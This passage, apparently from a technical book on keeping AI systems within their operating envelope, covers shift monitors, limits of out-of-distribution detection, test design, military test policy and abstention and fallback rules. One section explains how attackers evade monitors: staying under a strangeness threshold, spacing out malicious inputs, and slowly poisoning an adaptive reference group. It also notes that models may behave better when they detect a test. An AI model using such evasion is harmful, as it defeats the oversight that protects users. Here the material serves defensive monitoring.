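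With 1,000 scores in each group, a gap above about 0.06 would arise by chance only one time in 20.

If the engineer runs the test every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%. A stricter daily threshold would lower that chance but also make real changes harder to detect. The engineer must also choose the batch size in advance, without knowing how much data it will take to detect the next change. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives both problems as reasons that batch tests are badly suited to a system in continuous use.

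Sequential tests avoid the problem by treating the evidence as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, with each new input, that conditions have changed. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so a large gain is evidence that something has. Statisticians call the gambler's running total $M_t$ a martingale because its expected next value equals its present value if nothing has changed.

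Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the basic version for AI systems. One update for a new X-ray works like this.

1. The monitor gives the X-ray a score for strangeness. Suppose that 4 of the 99 reference X-rays have higher scores.
2. It turns the rank into a number between 0 and 1, called a p-value, using a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 to place the X-ray within its rank. If $u$ is 0.5,

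$$p_t = \frac{4 + u}{99 + 1} = 0.045$$

3. It works out the result of the bet. A gambler who expects strange inputs, and so small p-values, can use

$$b(p_t) = 1 - (p_t - 0.5) = 1.455$$

4. It multiplies. If the gambler had 8 before, then

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times b(p_t) = 8 \times 1.455 = 11.64$$

5. It raises an alarm if $M_t$ has reached $1/a$, where $a$ is the false alarm rate that the hospital will tolerate. For 5% the alarm level is 20, so there is no alarm yet. Two more X-rays as strange as this one would bring the total to 24.6 and set it off.

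An ordinary X-ray with a p-value of 0.8 would have multiplied the money by 0.7. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the multiplier averages exactly 1.

The guarantee comes from a result that Jean Ville proved in 1939, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts. If nothing has changed,

$$P\left(M_t \text{ ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{a}\right) \le a$$

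If a gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20, fair bets cannot raise the average outcome above 1. The average would be above 1 if more than one gambler in 20 finished with 20, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives an everyday version of this limit, which is that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. The hospital can therefore check the total after every X-ray, for years, and the chance of ever having a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

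The limit on false alarms is often cautious. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a test set at 5% might have only a 3.2% chance of a false alarm. Engineers who commit in advance to a stopping date can sometimes use a lower alarm threshold and detect changes sooner.

### Changes that come late

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee quick detection. If the basic method adds each new X-ray to the reference group, unusual ones soon make later unusual ones look normal. A fixed reference group solves this but requires a small penalty on each bet, because a limited sample never represents ordinary conditions exactly.

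The other weakness is that the gambler usually loses money while the inputs are ordinary, because the average multiplier of 1 depends on a few large wins. With the bet used above, the logarithm of the money falls by about 0.045 per ordinary X-ray. From a fresh start, eight X-rays with a p-value of 0.045 would trigger the alarm. After 1,000 ordinary X-rays, it would take about 130, because the gambler would first have to win back the losses. Real monitors adjust their bets and lose less, but they still take longer to trigger the alarm after a long ordinary period.

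Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the initial money among many gamblers, each of whom holds a share as cash until a different starting time. Whenever the change comes, one of them is about to start and has lost nothing. The shares still add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. In their main test with real images, a classifier processed 8,000 clean photographs and then badly corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the new method typically raised the alarm after 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for the earlier method, which used a fixed reference group. Liu and colleagues also prove that any monitor with this kind of lifelong guarantee must slow down somewhat, though the delay needs to grow only with the logarithm of the waiting time.

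### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A monitor that detects every change will raise alarms about changes that don't matter. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose hospital begins to see more young adults. This doesn't need an alarm, because the training data include plenty of young adults and their risk is easier to predict. The monitor should raise an alarm if the hospital begins to see many more elderly patients than the training data covered, or if a new microbe starts to make children severely ill.

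Their monitor adjusts the reference group to match a mild change in the patients and raises an alarm only if the model's errors still look abnormal. Running a second martingale on the patients' characteristics alone helps identify the cause of an alarm. If the errors change but the patients' characteristics don't, the relation between the patients' data and the illness has probably changed, as it would with the new microbe.

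This requires knowing which patients had sepsis. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) also needs true outcomes, since it tracks the error rate directly, though it allows constant checking. But a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and an online shop may never learn which answers misled its customers.

Amoukou and colleagues try to monitor a model without knowing the true outcomes by training a second model to predict where the first will go wrong. These predictions are poor, but they only need to separate the worst cases from the rest. The monitor counts how many inputs fall in the high-error group and raises an alarm when the proportion rises by more than chance would explain. In tests with artificial changes to four datasets, it caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler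 version, which tracked the average predicted error, caught 67%, with 41% of its alarms false.

Natural changes were harder to detect. The researchers trained income models on US census data from one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version caught 1% of the harmful shifts. Missing about half of them is a serious weakness, but the monitor is still worth having for a company that would otherwise have no warning, because its alarms are nearly always right.

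The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of inputs the error predictor flags even though the main model handles them well does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic data and don't claim that the assumption always holds. The assumption belongs in the register with the others.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs can be detected in general

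All the scores so far come from examples inside the envelope, because developers seldom know what outside inputs will look like. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether detection can work in principle with only inside examples. It calls detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on those examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of examples grows, whatever outside inputs turn up later.

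Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error rate of a detector $h$ on inside inputs, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its error rate on outside inputs, and $\alpha$ the unknown proportion of inputs from outside. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

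Here $\inf_h$ means the lowest value that any available detector can reach or approach. The condition holds only if a single detector can do as well on inside inputs as the best detector for those alone, and as well on outside inputs as the best detector for those alone. Suppose that some blurred X-rays come from the hospital's own scanner on a bad day and others, which look the same, come from an unknown scanner. Accepting them all is perfect for the first group and rejecting them all is perfect for the second, but no detector can do both. The condition therefore fails, and no detector can work for all possible outside inputs.

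Even if inputs from inside and outside the envelope never look alike, it can be impossible to learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited flexibility that can accept infinitely many different inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to detectors that only rank inputs by strangeness, without a threshold.

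Both papers also give the main reply to the negative results, which is that practical problems are narrower. Detection is learnable under some realistic conditions, such as when the outside images differ clearly from the inside ones in both subject and style. For a standard kind of neural network, when the inside and outside images don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is so large that this result gives little practical reassurance. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reports that a weaker definition of learning turns several of the negative results into positive ones, though detection can still fail when there is no overlap. Fang and colleagues recommend designing a detector for each situation instead of looking for a universal one.

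Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a low confidence score means the model is unsure which of its classes fits, not that the input belongs to none of them. A classifier of cats and dogs may be very sure that an aeroplane is a cat if the plane has the features that separate cats from dogs in the training photographs.

Distances between features have a similar flaw, because a network learns only the features its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance was larger for a dog than for an image of a trained class only 54% of the time, where chance would give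 50%.

Across 14 larger image classifiers, with thresholds set to pass 95% of ordinary images, detectors based on confidence scores also passed more than 60% of the outside images on average. In the example of a million inputs, such a detector would raise fewer than 400 true alarms instead of 950, among the same 50,000 false ones. Detection was worse for the language model BART. Li and colleagues tested a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 96% accuracy. When they gave it sentences from two other collections, more than 90% of them passed as familiar.

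The usual remedies helped only partly. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest confused some inside and outside images in a way that no score based on its features could fix. Training a model to give uncertain predictions on a set of odd images improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in a new style by more than 10 points. Li and colleagues also added an "anything else" class. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in that class, but not hamsters and mice.

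How much this criticism matters depends on what the monitor is for. One of BART's two unfamiliar collections poses the same task as its training data, so accepting those sentences may do no harm. If developers want to know whether the model is likely to be wrong, its uncertainty is reasonable to measure, and the model monitor in the runway experiment did beat random rejection. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to cope with a new hospital's images instead of flagging them. But the criticism still holds for new kinds of object, such as the aeroplane that the model confidently calls a cat. That image is outside the envelope and misclassified, and the model's uncertainty doesn't reveal either problem.

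Direct checks avoid both objections because a person has specified the boundary. The hamster result also suggests that statistical detectors are more reliable for departures that developers can name and collect examples of, such as fog on a runway camera.

### What monitors miss

The shop's agent could pass every check on the day refunds become instant, because nobody monitors a delay they haven't recognized as a safety feature. People also tend not to monitor assumptions they are sure of, such as the Anthropic testers' belief that their sandbox was offline.

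Some changes leave the inputs unchanged, like the new disease whose shadows resemble pneumonia on an X-ray. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) states that a change purely in how outcomes depend on inputs cannot be identified without the outcomes. The hospital therefore has to keep checking a sample of diagnoses.

With language models, a monitor can also miss a departure by examining too small a unit. Each message in Laban and colleagues' split tasks was an ordinary sentence, so scoring the messages separately would have missed the departure, but counting them would have revealed it.

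Attackers are the hardest case because they can take the monitor into account. If $s(x)$ is now a score for strangeness and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold, an attacker looks for

$$\max_x \; \text{harm}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x) \le \tau$$

Anyone who can see which inputs the system refuses can search by trial and error for one it accepts, and an email carrying a prompt injection can be as fluent and polite as ordinary email. Dario and colleagues class such attacks as errors on familiar-looking inputs, which checks of declared conditions and tests for unusual images are not meant to catch.

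A patient attacker can give a sequential test little evidence to accumulate. One malicious message in 10,000 hardly changes the gambler's money, and Ville's inequality doesn't limit the chance of missing an attack. If the monitor adds recent inputs to its reference group, the attacker can also send slightly odd messages for months until odd ones count as normal. A fixed reference group prevents that, but the developers have to replace it whenever their ordinary customers change.

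## Testing at and beyond the limits

A monitor can report that a system has left its envelope only once the system is in use. Testers can find out earlier how the system behaves near and beyond its limits, but only if they test it under those conditions, because a good average score can come almost entirely from easy ones.

### What an average score leaves out

Suppose the online shop tries its refund agent in 10,000 test conversations and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

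$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if the agent passes all 10,000 tests, the shop can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.03% of conversations like the ones tested.

If only 50 of those tests were long sessions, however, the limit for long sessions is $3/50$, or 6%. Suppose that 30% of real conversations are long. The overall limit is then

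$$0.3 \times 6\% + 0.7 \times 0.03\% \approx 1.8\%$$

or 60 times the first figure. The agent may handle long sessions perfectly well, but the shop has hardly any evidence either way, and another 10,000 short conversations wouldn't add any. It would do better to choose its tests in the proportions of real use. The rule of three then applies to all 10,000 at once.

| Long sessions tested | Short sessions tested | Limit for long sessions | Overall limit |
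|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,950 | 6% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The mix of tests matters just as much when failures are common. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94%. A tester who reverses those numbers measures 86% and rejects the program. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there would be 90.7%.

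### Sampling tests from the declared domain

Testers can start from the written ODD and check how well their tests cover it. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides coverage into completeness and representativeness, in line with the European aviation agency's objectives. Data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative if they follow the distribution it prescribes. But many ODDs prescribe no distribution and list conditions such as rain and fog without their frequencies.

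Wiesbrock proposes modeling the ODD as a probability distribution and drawing tests from it. The main example is a driverless train that has to detect obstacles.

1. Engineers list what the train can meet, such as types of line, curves, signals, road crossings and weather, and divide each property into classes. A curve might be "sharp" or "almost straight".
2. They look up how often each class occurs overall, for instance in weather records or railway statistics.
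3. They describe how the properties depend on each other. It doesn't snow in warm weather, and high-speed lines have gentler curves than urban ones.
4. An algorithm calculates how often each combination occurs. It keeps the overall frequencies and fits the dependencies as closely as they allow.
5. Testers draw random combinations and turn each class into a number, so that a "fast" car, defined as one going at 50 to 150 km/h, might get a speed of 87 km/h. A simulator then renders the scene.

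For step 4, suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If the two were independent, it would be warm and snowing 3% of the time. The algorithm moves that 3% into cold weather. Snow then falls 12.5% of the time when it is cold and never when it is warm, while the totals stay at 5% and 60%. Engineers don't have to fill in a table of every combination, which would soon become impossible to maintain.

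Random sampling also lets testers calculate how many tests they need. Suppose the failure rate has to be below 1%. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure would show this, but a system that fails 0.5% of the time would pass all 300 only 22% of the time. It is usually better to run more tests and tolerate a few failures. By a formula Wiesbrock gives, about 3,100 tests are enough to keep two risks at 5% each: rejecting a system that fails 0.5% of the time and accepting one that fails 1% of the time. For a limit of one in a million, the same formula gives about 32 million tests, so Wiesbrock recommends generating them in simulation.

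Testing on a representative sample can still hide poor performance for one group. Wiesbrock describes a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the groups are equally large, the train roughly meets the limit on average, but it is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person as a light-skinned one. The limit should therefore apply to each group separately, and the shop could likewise apply its limit separately to long sessions.

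Wiesbrock has demonstrated the modelling but has not yet used it to compare test methods on a real obstacle detector. The frequencies are also assumptions about the operating envelope, and they can change after the tests. Because the model describes only the ODD, it never produces tests for conditions outside the ODD.

### Longer runs, further steps and combinations

Some faults take time to appear, as the Patriot's clock error did. A hundred one-hour tests would have missed that error, but a single 20-hour test could have found it. In an endurance run, testers operate the system without a restart for longer than they expect any user to. They also record anything that grows, such as memory use or response time, because the growth can reveal a fault before the system fails. If they suspect a particular quantity, they may be able to skip the wait, for example by starting a clock at 100 hours,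 but only the full run will reveal problems with quantities they don't suspect.

Testers find a cliff edge by moving one condition past its limit in steps while keeping the rest fixed. The shop's agent has a limit of 30 messages, so they might run 200 conversations at each of 30, 40, 50 and 60 messages. If about 1% of conversations go wrong at 30, 40 and 50 messages and 15% at 60, the edge lies between 50 and 60, and the limit of 30 has a comfortable margin. If the jump came at 32, the shop would want a lower limit.

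A system's declared limit can be far from the point where its performance drops. The runway detector in the previous section was about as accurate outside its declared landing cone as inside it, but blur and noise made it much worse. Dario and colleagues point out that the boundaries engineers set for a whole system don't always match the boundaries in the data that affect the model. A stepwise test can show which conditions do affect it.

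*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested language models by hiding one fact in a text, asking a question that shared almost no words with that fact, and lengthening the text in stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Most of the other models fell below half of their own short-text scores. These losses came well within the models' advertised limits, which were all at least 128,000 tokens. Newer models may stay accurate on longer texts, but a developer would have to repeat the test to know.

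Changing one condition at a time misses faults that occur only when two conditions combine, such as a long conversation and a customer writing in a second language. Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different conditions. *Coverage-Driven Verification* cites work by Diemert that used combinations and expert judgement to reduce a large ODD to a manageable set of scenarios.

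Wiesbrock objects that such tests ignore how often each combination occurs, so their average score is not valid for real use. That is true of the average, but testers choose combinations mainly to find faults, and they can estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample. Wiesbrock also argues that one wrong answer doesn't make an AI system defective. This is reasonable when a program mistakes a cat for a dog, but much less so when an agent sends a private file to a stranger.

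### Breaking assumptions and searching for failures

Testers can work through an assumption register one entry at a time, making that assumption false while keeping the others true. They check whether the system does harm and whether the signal and response listed in the register work. For the shop, a tester could make refunds in a test account go out immediately and see whether anyone stops the wrong ones in time. If the payment company's notice of faster payments never reached the finance manager, the shop would know that its signal doesn't work.

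These tests can also reveal precautions that fail together. The Anthropic testers' false belief that their sandbox was offline weakened two other precautions at once. If they had deliberately connected a sandbox to a harmless dummy network, they could have seen what the models did. Testing each assumption in a register of 20 takes 20 tests, but testing every pair takes 190, so testers would have to pick the pairs most likely to fail for the same reason.

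Random tests can easily miss failures that an attacker could find. If one wording in 100,000 makes the agent pay a false claim, 10,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of including it. In an adversarial search, a person or program changes the input after each attempt and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to failure. The rule of three doesn't apply to the results, because the attempts are not a random sample of use. A search that finds a failure doesn't show how common it is. If the search finds nothing, people with more skill or time might still find a failure, and a model that detected signs of a test may have behaved better than it would in use.

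### Shadow running and staged release

Real traffic contains conditions that nobody thought to list. In shadow running, the new version receives the same inputs as the old one, but only the old version's answers reach users, so the developer can compare the two at little risk. This tests single answers fairly well but long sessions badly, because users respond to the old version. If a customer replies to the old version's first message, the new version has to continue a conversation that it would have started differently.

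The next step is a staged release, in which the new version serves a small share of users and the developer increases the share if the results are good. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and gives the new version 1% of them. If the new version pays a wrong refund in one conversation in 50, the shop can expect two wrong refunds on the first day instead of 200. A rare fault takes much longer to show up. The shop needs 10,000 conversations without a fault to bring the upper limit on the fault rate down to 0.03%, which takes 100 days at 100 conversations a day.

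Developers often move to the next stage of a rollout after a fixed number of days, but a count of the conditions that have occurred would be a better guide. A week in the quiet season might include few long sessions and none of the rush of returns after Christmas. If the first users are employees or volunteers, they probably phrase their requests more clearly than an angry customer does. Developers also learn of some failures late, for example when a customer disputes a refund a month afterwards.

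### How far simulation can stand in for the field

Simulation is the only practical way to run 32 million tests, or to test dangerous situations such as a person standing in front of a train. But more runs reduce only the error from chance. Suppose a simulator leaves out a condition that makes up 0.1% of real use, and the system fails half the time in that condition. A million simulated runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.0003%, but the true rate would be at least 0.05%, more than 160 times that bound.

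Simulated people can be unrealistic as well, like the unfailingly complete users in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a simulated car hits a barrier, engineers can recreate the scene on a test track to see whether the failure is real, but if the car passes, they have no particular scene to check. They can still estimate the simulator's error by running a few hundred of the same conditions in simulation and in the field. If the system never fails in simulation but fails 5% of the time in the field, even a million clean simulated runs are little evidence that it is reliable. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, takes a similar view and wants digital models coupled with live data to validate and update them.

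### When to test again

When the users change, a new calculation may be enough. If the share of long sessions at the shop rises from 30% to 60%, the overall limit in the first example rises from 1.8% to 3.6%. The shop can calculate this from the old results, and needs new tests only if 3.6% is too high or if the new customers do something it has never tested.

A new tool requires more testing. When the shop gives its agent a web browser, the old results on refund rules may still be useful, but they don't cover instructions from strangers on web pages. The shop should test the browser on its own and then together with the agent's power to pay refunds, since the harm would come from the combination.

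A new model puts every earlier result about behaviour in doubt, even if the supplier calls it a small update. The quickest check is to run both versions on the same cases and examine each difference. If the new model corrects 50 old mistakes and makes 20 new ones, its average score improves, but the developer still has 20 new failures to examine. Longer tests are harder to repeat, and a developer who changes models every month can't complete a 100-day release stage with any of them.

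Surroundings also change without anyone altering the system, so these triggers can't replace periodic tests.

### Operational testing in the US military

In operational testing, military testers check whether a system works under realistic field conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), written by the Defense Department's operational test office (DOT&E), sets the rules for AI. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The data must represent expected operations, include out-of-distribution examples, and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers gather evidence across the full range of operation and evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do when it leaves its operating envelope. They also try to deceive the model and poison its data.

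Simulation complements live tests under these rules, particularly for rare and dangerous conditions. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests once the system is in service, and testers must support ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

These demanding rules don't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E intended to add both once test procedures had matured. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes to other manuals up to July 2026 but none to this one.

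Meanwhile, the military has been adopting generative AI quickly. A strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Defense Department's current name, calls for giving three million personnel direct access to leading models and developing agents to help manage battles. It directs officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. It also lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, though not the tests that Congress requires.

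Other guidance fills part of the gap. The Department of Defense has published guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system, including *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Another, *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), calls for repeated evaluation as a system's capabilities grow. Congress has also ordered a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). New models come out every few months, so many of those in use today will be gone by then.

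The memo argues for speed on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay can kill, and it may have done so at Dhahran, where the Patriot's corrected software arrived a day late. But if Skeel is right, the fault came from a hurried wartime change that nobody had tested over a long run.

The test office also has far fewer people than before. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut what the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) calls redundant and non-essential functions. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees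 fell from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing or closed, but that still leaves nearly four programmes per post, up from about two. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most other units.

Staff told GAO that they now oversee more programmes, some in fields they don't know well, and that troops are more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

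GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty system reaching troops undetected, as Military Times notes. Fewer testers would also be less likely to detect such a case. Outsiders have less information too, because all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

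## Refusing to operate outside the envelope

A system that reaches one of its limits can refuse to continue. That would have been safer for Waymo's car at the flooded road, but refusal also has drawbacks, so designers have to decide when the system should refuse and what it should do instead.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a model should decline to answer dates from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer cost nothing and declining cost $c$. If the model's chance of being wrong on input $x$ is $r(x)$, answering costs $r(x)$ on average. The model should therefore decline when

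$$r(x) > c$$

The cost $c$ is a ratio. If a wrong diagnosis costs a hospital £1,000 and a radiologist's reading costs £200, $c$ is 0.2. For a choice between two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as two cut-offs. With $c = 0.2$, the pneumonia model reports pneumonia if its probability is above 80%, reports a healthy patient if it is below 20%, and refers everything in between to the radiologist. The model's probability only has to be on the right side of each cut-off, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

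The cut-offs move if some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed case of pneumonia has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.25 and a referral 0.1. At a pneumonia probability of $p$, the expected loss is $p$ for answering "healthy" and $0.25(1-p)$ for answering "pneumonia". Referral has the lowest expected loss when both of these exceed 0.1, which happens when $p$ is between 10% and 60%.

A model that declines more often makes fewer errors on the cases it keeps. Its coverage is the share of cases it handles. Suppose 1,000 X-rays fall into four groups: 600 with a 1% chance of error, 250 with 8%, 100 with 25% and 50 with 40%.

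| X-rays declined | Coverage | Errors | Error rate on handled cases | Total cost if $c=0.2$ | Total cost if $c=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71 | 7.1% | 71 | 71 |
| The 40% group | 95% | 51 | 5.4% | 61 | 53.5 |
| Also the 25% group | 85% | 26 | 3.1% | 56 | 33.5 |
| Also the 8% group | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 86 | 26 |

With $c=0.2$, the hospital does best by declining 150 X-rays, as the rule implies. If referrals cost a quarter as much ($c=0.05$), it should decline 400. An error rate is of little use without the coverage, because a developer can lower it by declining more cases.

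### Confidence outside the envelope

Chow's rule requires the true chance of error, but a system has only the model's own estimate. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model's error rate on the 600 easiest X-rays rises from 1% to 15% while its confidence stays the same. The system still declines 150 X-rays, so the hospital can't detect the change from the number of referrals. Errors among the 850 X-rays it handles rise from 26 to 110, or 12.9%.

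Researchers have found this pattern in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested models on artificial shifts and on cancer images from a hospital system outside the training data, and concluded that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had models for satellite and aerial images decline the 10% of images they were least confident about. This improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain fell to zero as the shift became more severe. For the most overconfident models the gain became negative, meaning they were right more often on the images they declined than on the ones they answered.

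Low confidence is still a reasonable ground for declining a hard case inside the envelope, but outside it the direct checks described earlier should take priority. If nobody has tested the model on a scanner, the hospital should refer all of that scanner's X-rays, including those the model classifies with 99% confidence.

### What the system does instead

A classifier can abstain on an X-ray and leave it for a person to read, but a moving car or an agent halfway through a task needs a fallback. Each common fallback design depends on its own assumptions.

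| Design | Time | Staff | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard interlock, which blocks the action | It works before the action takes effect | Someone can release it later | Doing nothing is safe |
| Reduced function, such as a lower speed or fewer tools | The system can change mode before harm occurs | Few or none | The reduced mode is inside the envelope |
| Handover to a person | The person has long enough to understand the situation | Enough people are free and alert | The system stays safe while it waits |
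| Switch to a simpler controller | The switch comes early enough for recovery | None at first | The simple controller can keep the system safe from its present state |
| Minimal risk condition | The system can reach it before harm occurs | Someone can come and recover the system | A safe place to stop is within reach |

An interlock suits the shop's refund agent. If the payment software rejects any refund above £100, no customer can get a larger one by persuading the agent. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, because it can't safely stop operating.

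The fourth design is often called Simplex, after an arrangement that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, perhaps a learned one, normally runs the system. Engineers also build a simple controller that they can verify, and work out the states from which it can still keep the system safe. A switch hands control to the simple one before the system leaves those states. For a car approaching an obstacle at speed $v$, with braking $a$ and a check every $\Delta t$ seconds, the switch has to happen while the distance is still at least

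$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,\Delta t$$

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a check every half second, the stopping distance is 50 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking, it is 90 metres. A brake controller verified only for dry roads would take over too late in the rain, when the complex controller is also more likely to need overriding.

Handing control to a person can also take too long. A car at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres if the person needs ten seconds to work out what is going on. Hsu and colleagues, who grade bank agents by autonomy, place the main risk at tier 3 in the handover, because people who supervise a competent system become slow to react and approve actions by reflex. At tier 4 the software blocks actions outside the envelope, moves the system to a tested safe state, and then notifies a person. They argue that this can be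 safer than tier 3 if the human fallback is unreliable. A bank can measure how reliable its reviewers are by occasionally proposing harmless but wrong actions and counting how many they catch.

What qualifies as a minimal risk condition depends on what counts as safe. A stopped car is usually less dangerous to its passengers than a moving one, but it can block an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Smith calls for the SAE International standard to set a minimum requirement for the condition. The standard requires a level 4 car to provide its own fallback, while a level 3 car can rely on a person. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

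### Rejected eye scans in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system had a cautious fallback that ended up burdening patients. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand aimed to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million diabetic patients each year. It had only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's system was supposed to deliver one within ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%.

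For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the clinics had trouble producing images of the quality the model required. The model was trained on high-quality scans and rejected images below a set standard. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

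Rejecting a blurred image is sensible if the blur could hide a leaking blood vessel. But a rejection could mean travel and a lost day's work for the patient, and none of that burden fell on Google. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time trying to retake or edit images. A retake helps if the patient blinked, but if the room is too bright or too dark, the second image and the next patient's will probably fail for the same reason.

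The fallback relied on specialists' time, which was also limited. The country had wanted the system because it had too few specialists. Screening 60% of 4.5 million people means 2.7 million screenings a year. If the system sent one patient in five to a specialist because of a poor image, that would add 540,000 visits a year, or about 11 per specialist every working day.

The researchers changed the fallback during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral. This still required specialists, but it spared some patients an unnecessary trip. It lowered $c$ without changing the model's threshold.

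Slow internet also limited screening. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, so even a clinic with perfect lighting could process at most 40 to 60 images an hour over one connection. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a Thai trial that screened 7,651 people from December 2018 to March 2020, found the system 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. The trial referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that includes referrals for eye disease and poor vision as well as for ungradable images.

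### The San Francisco blackout

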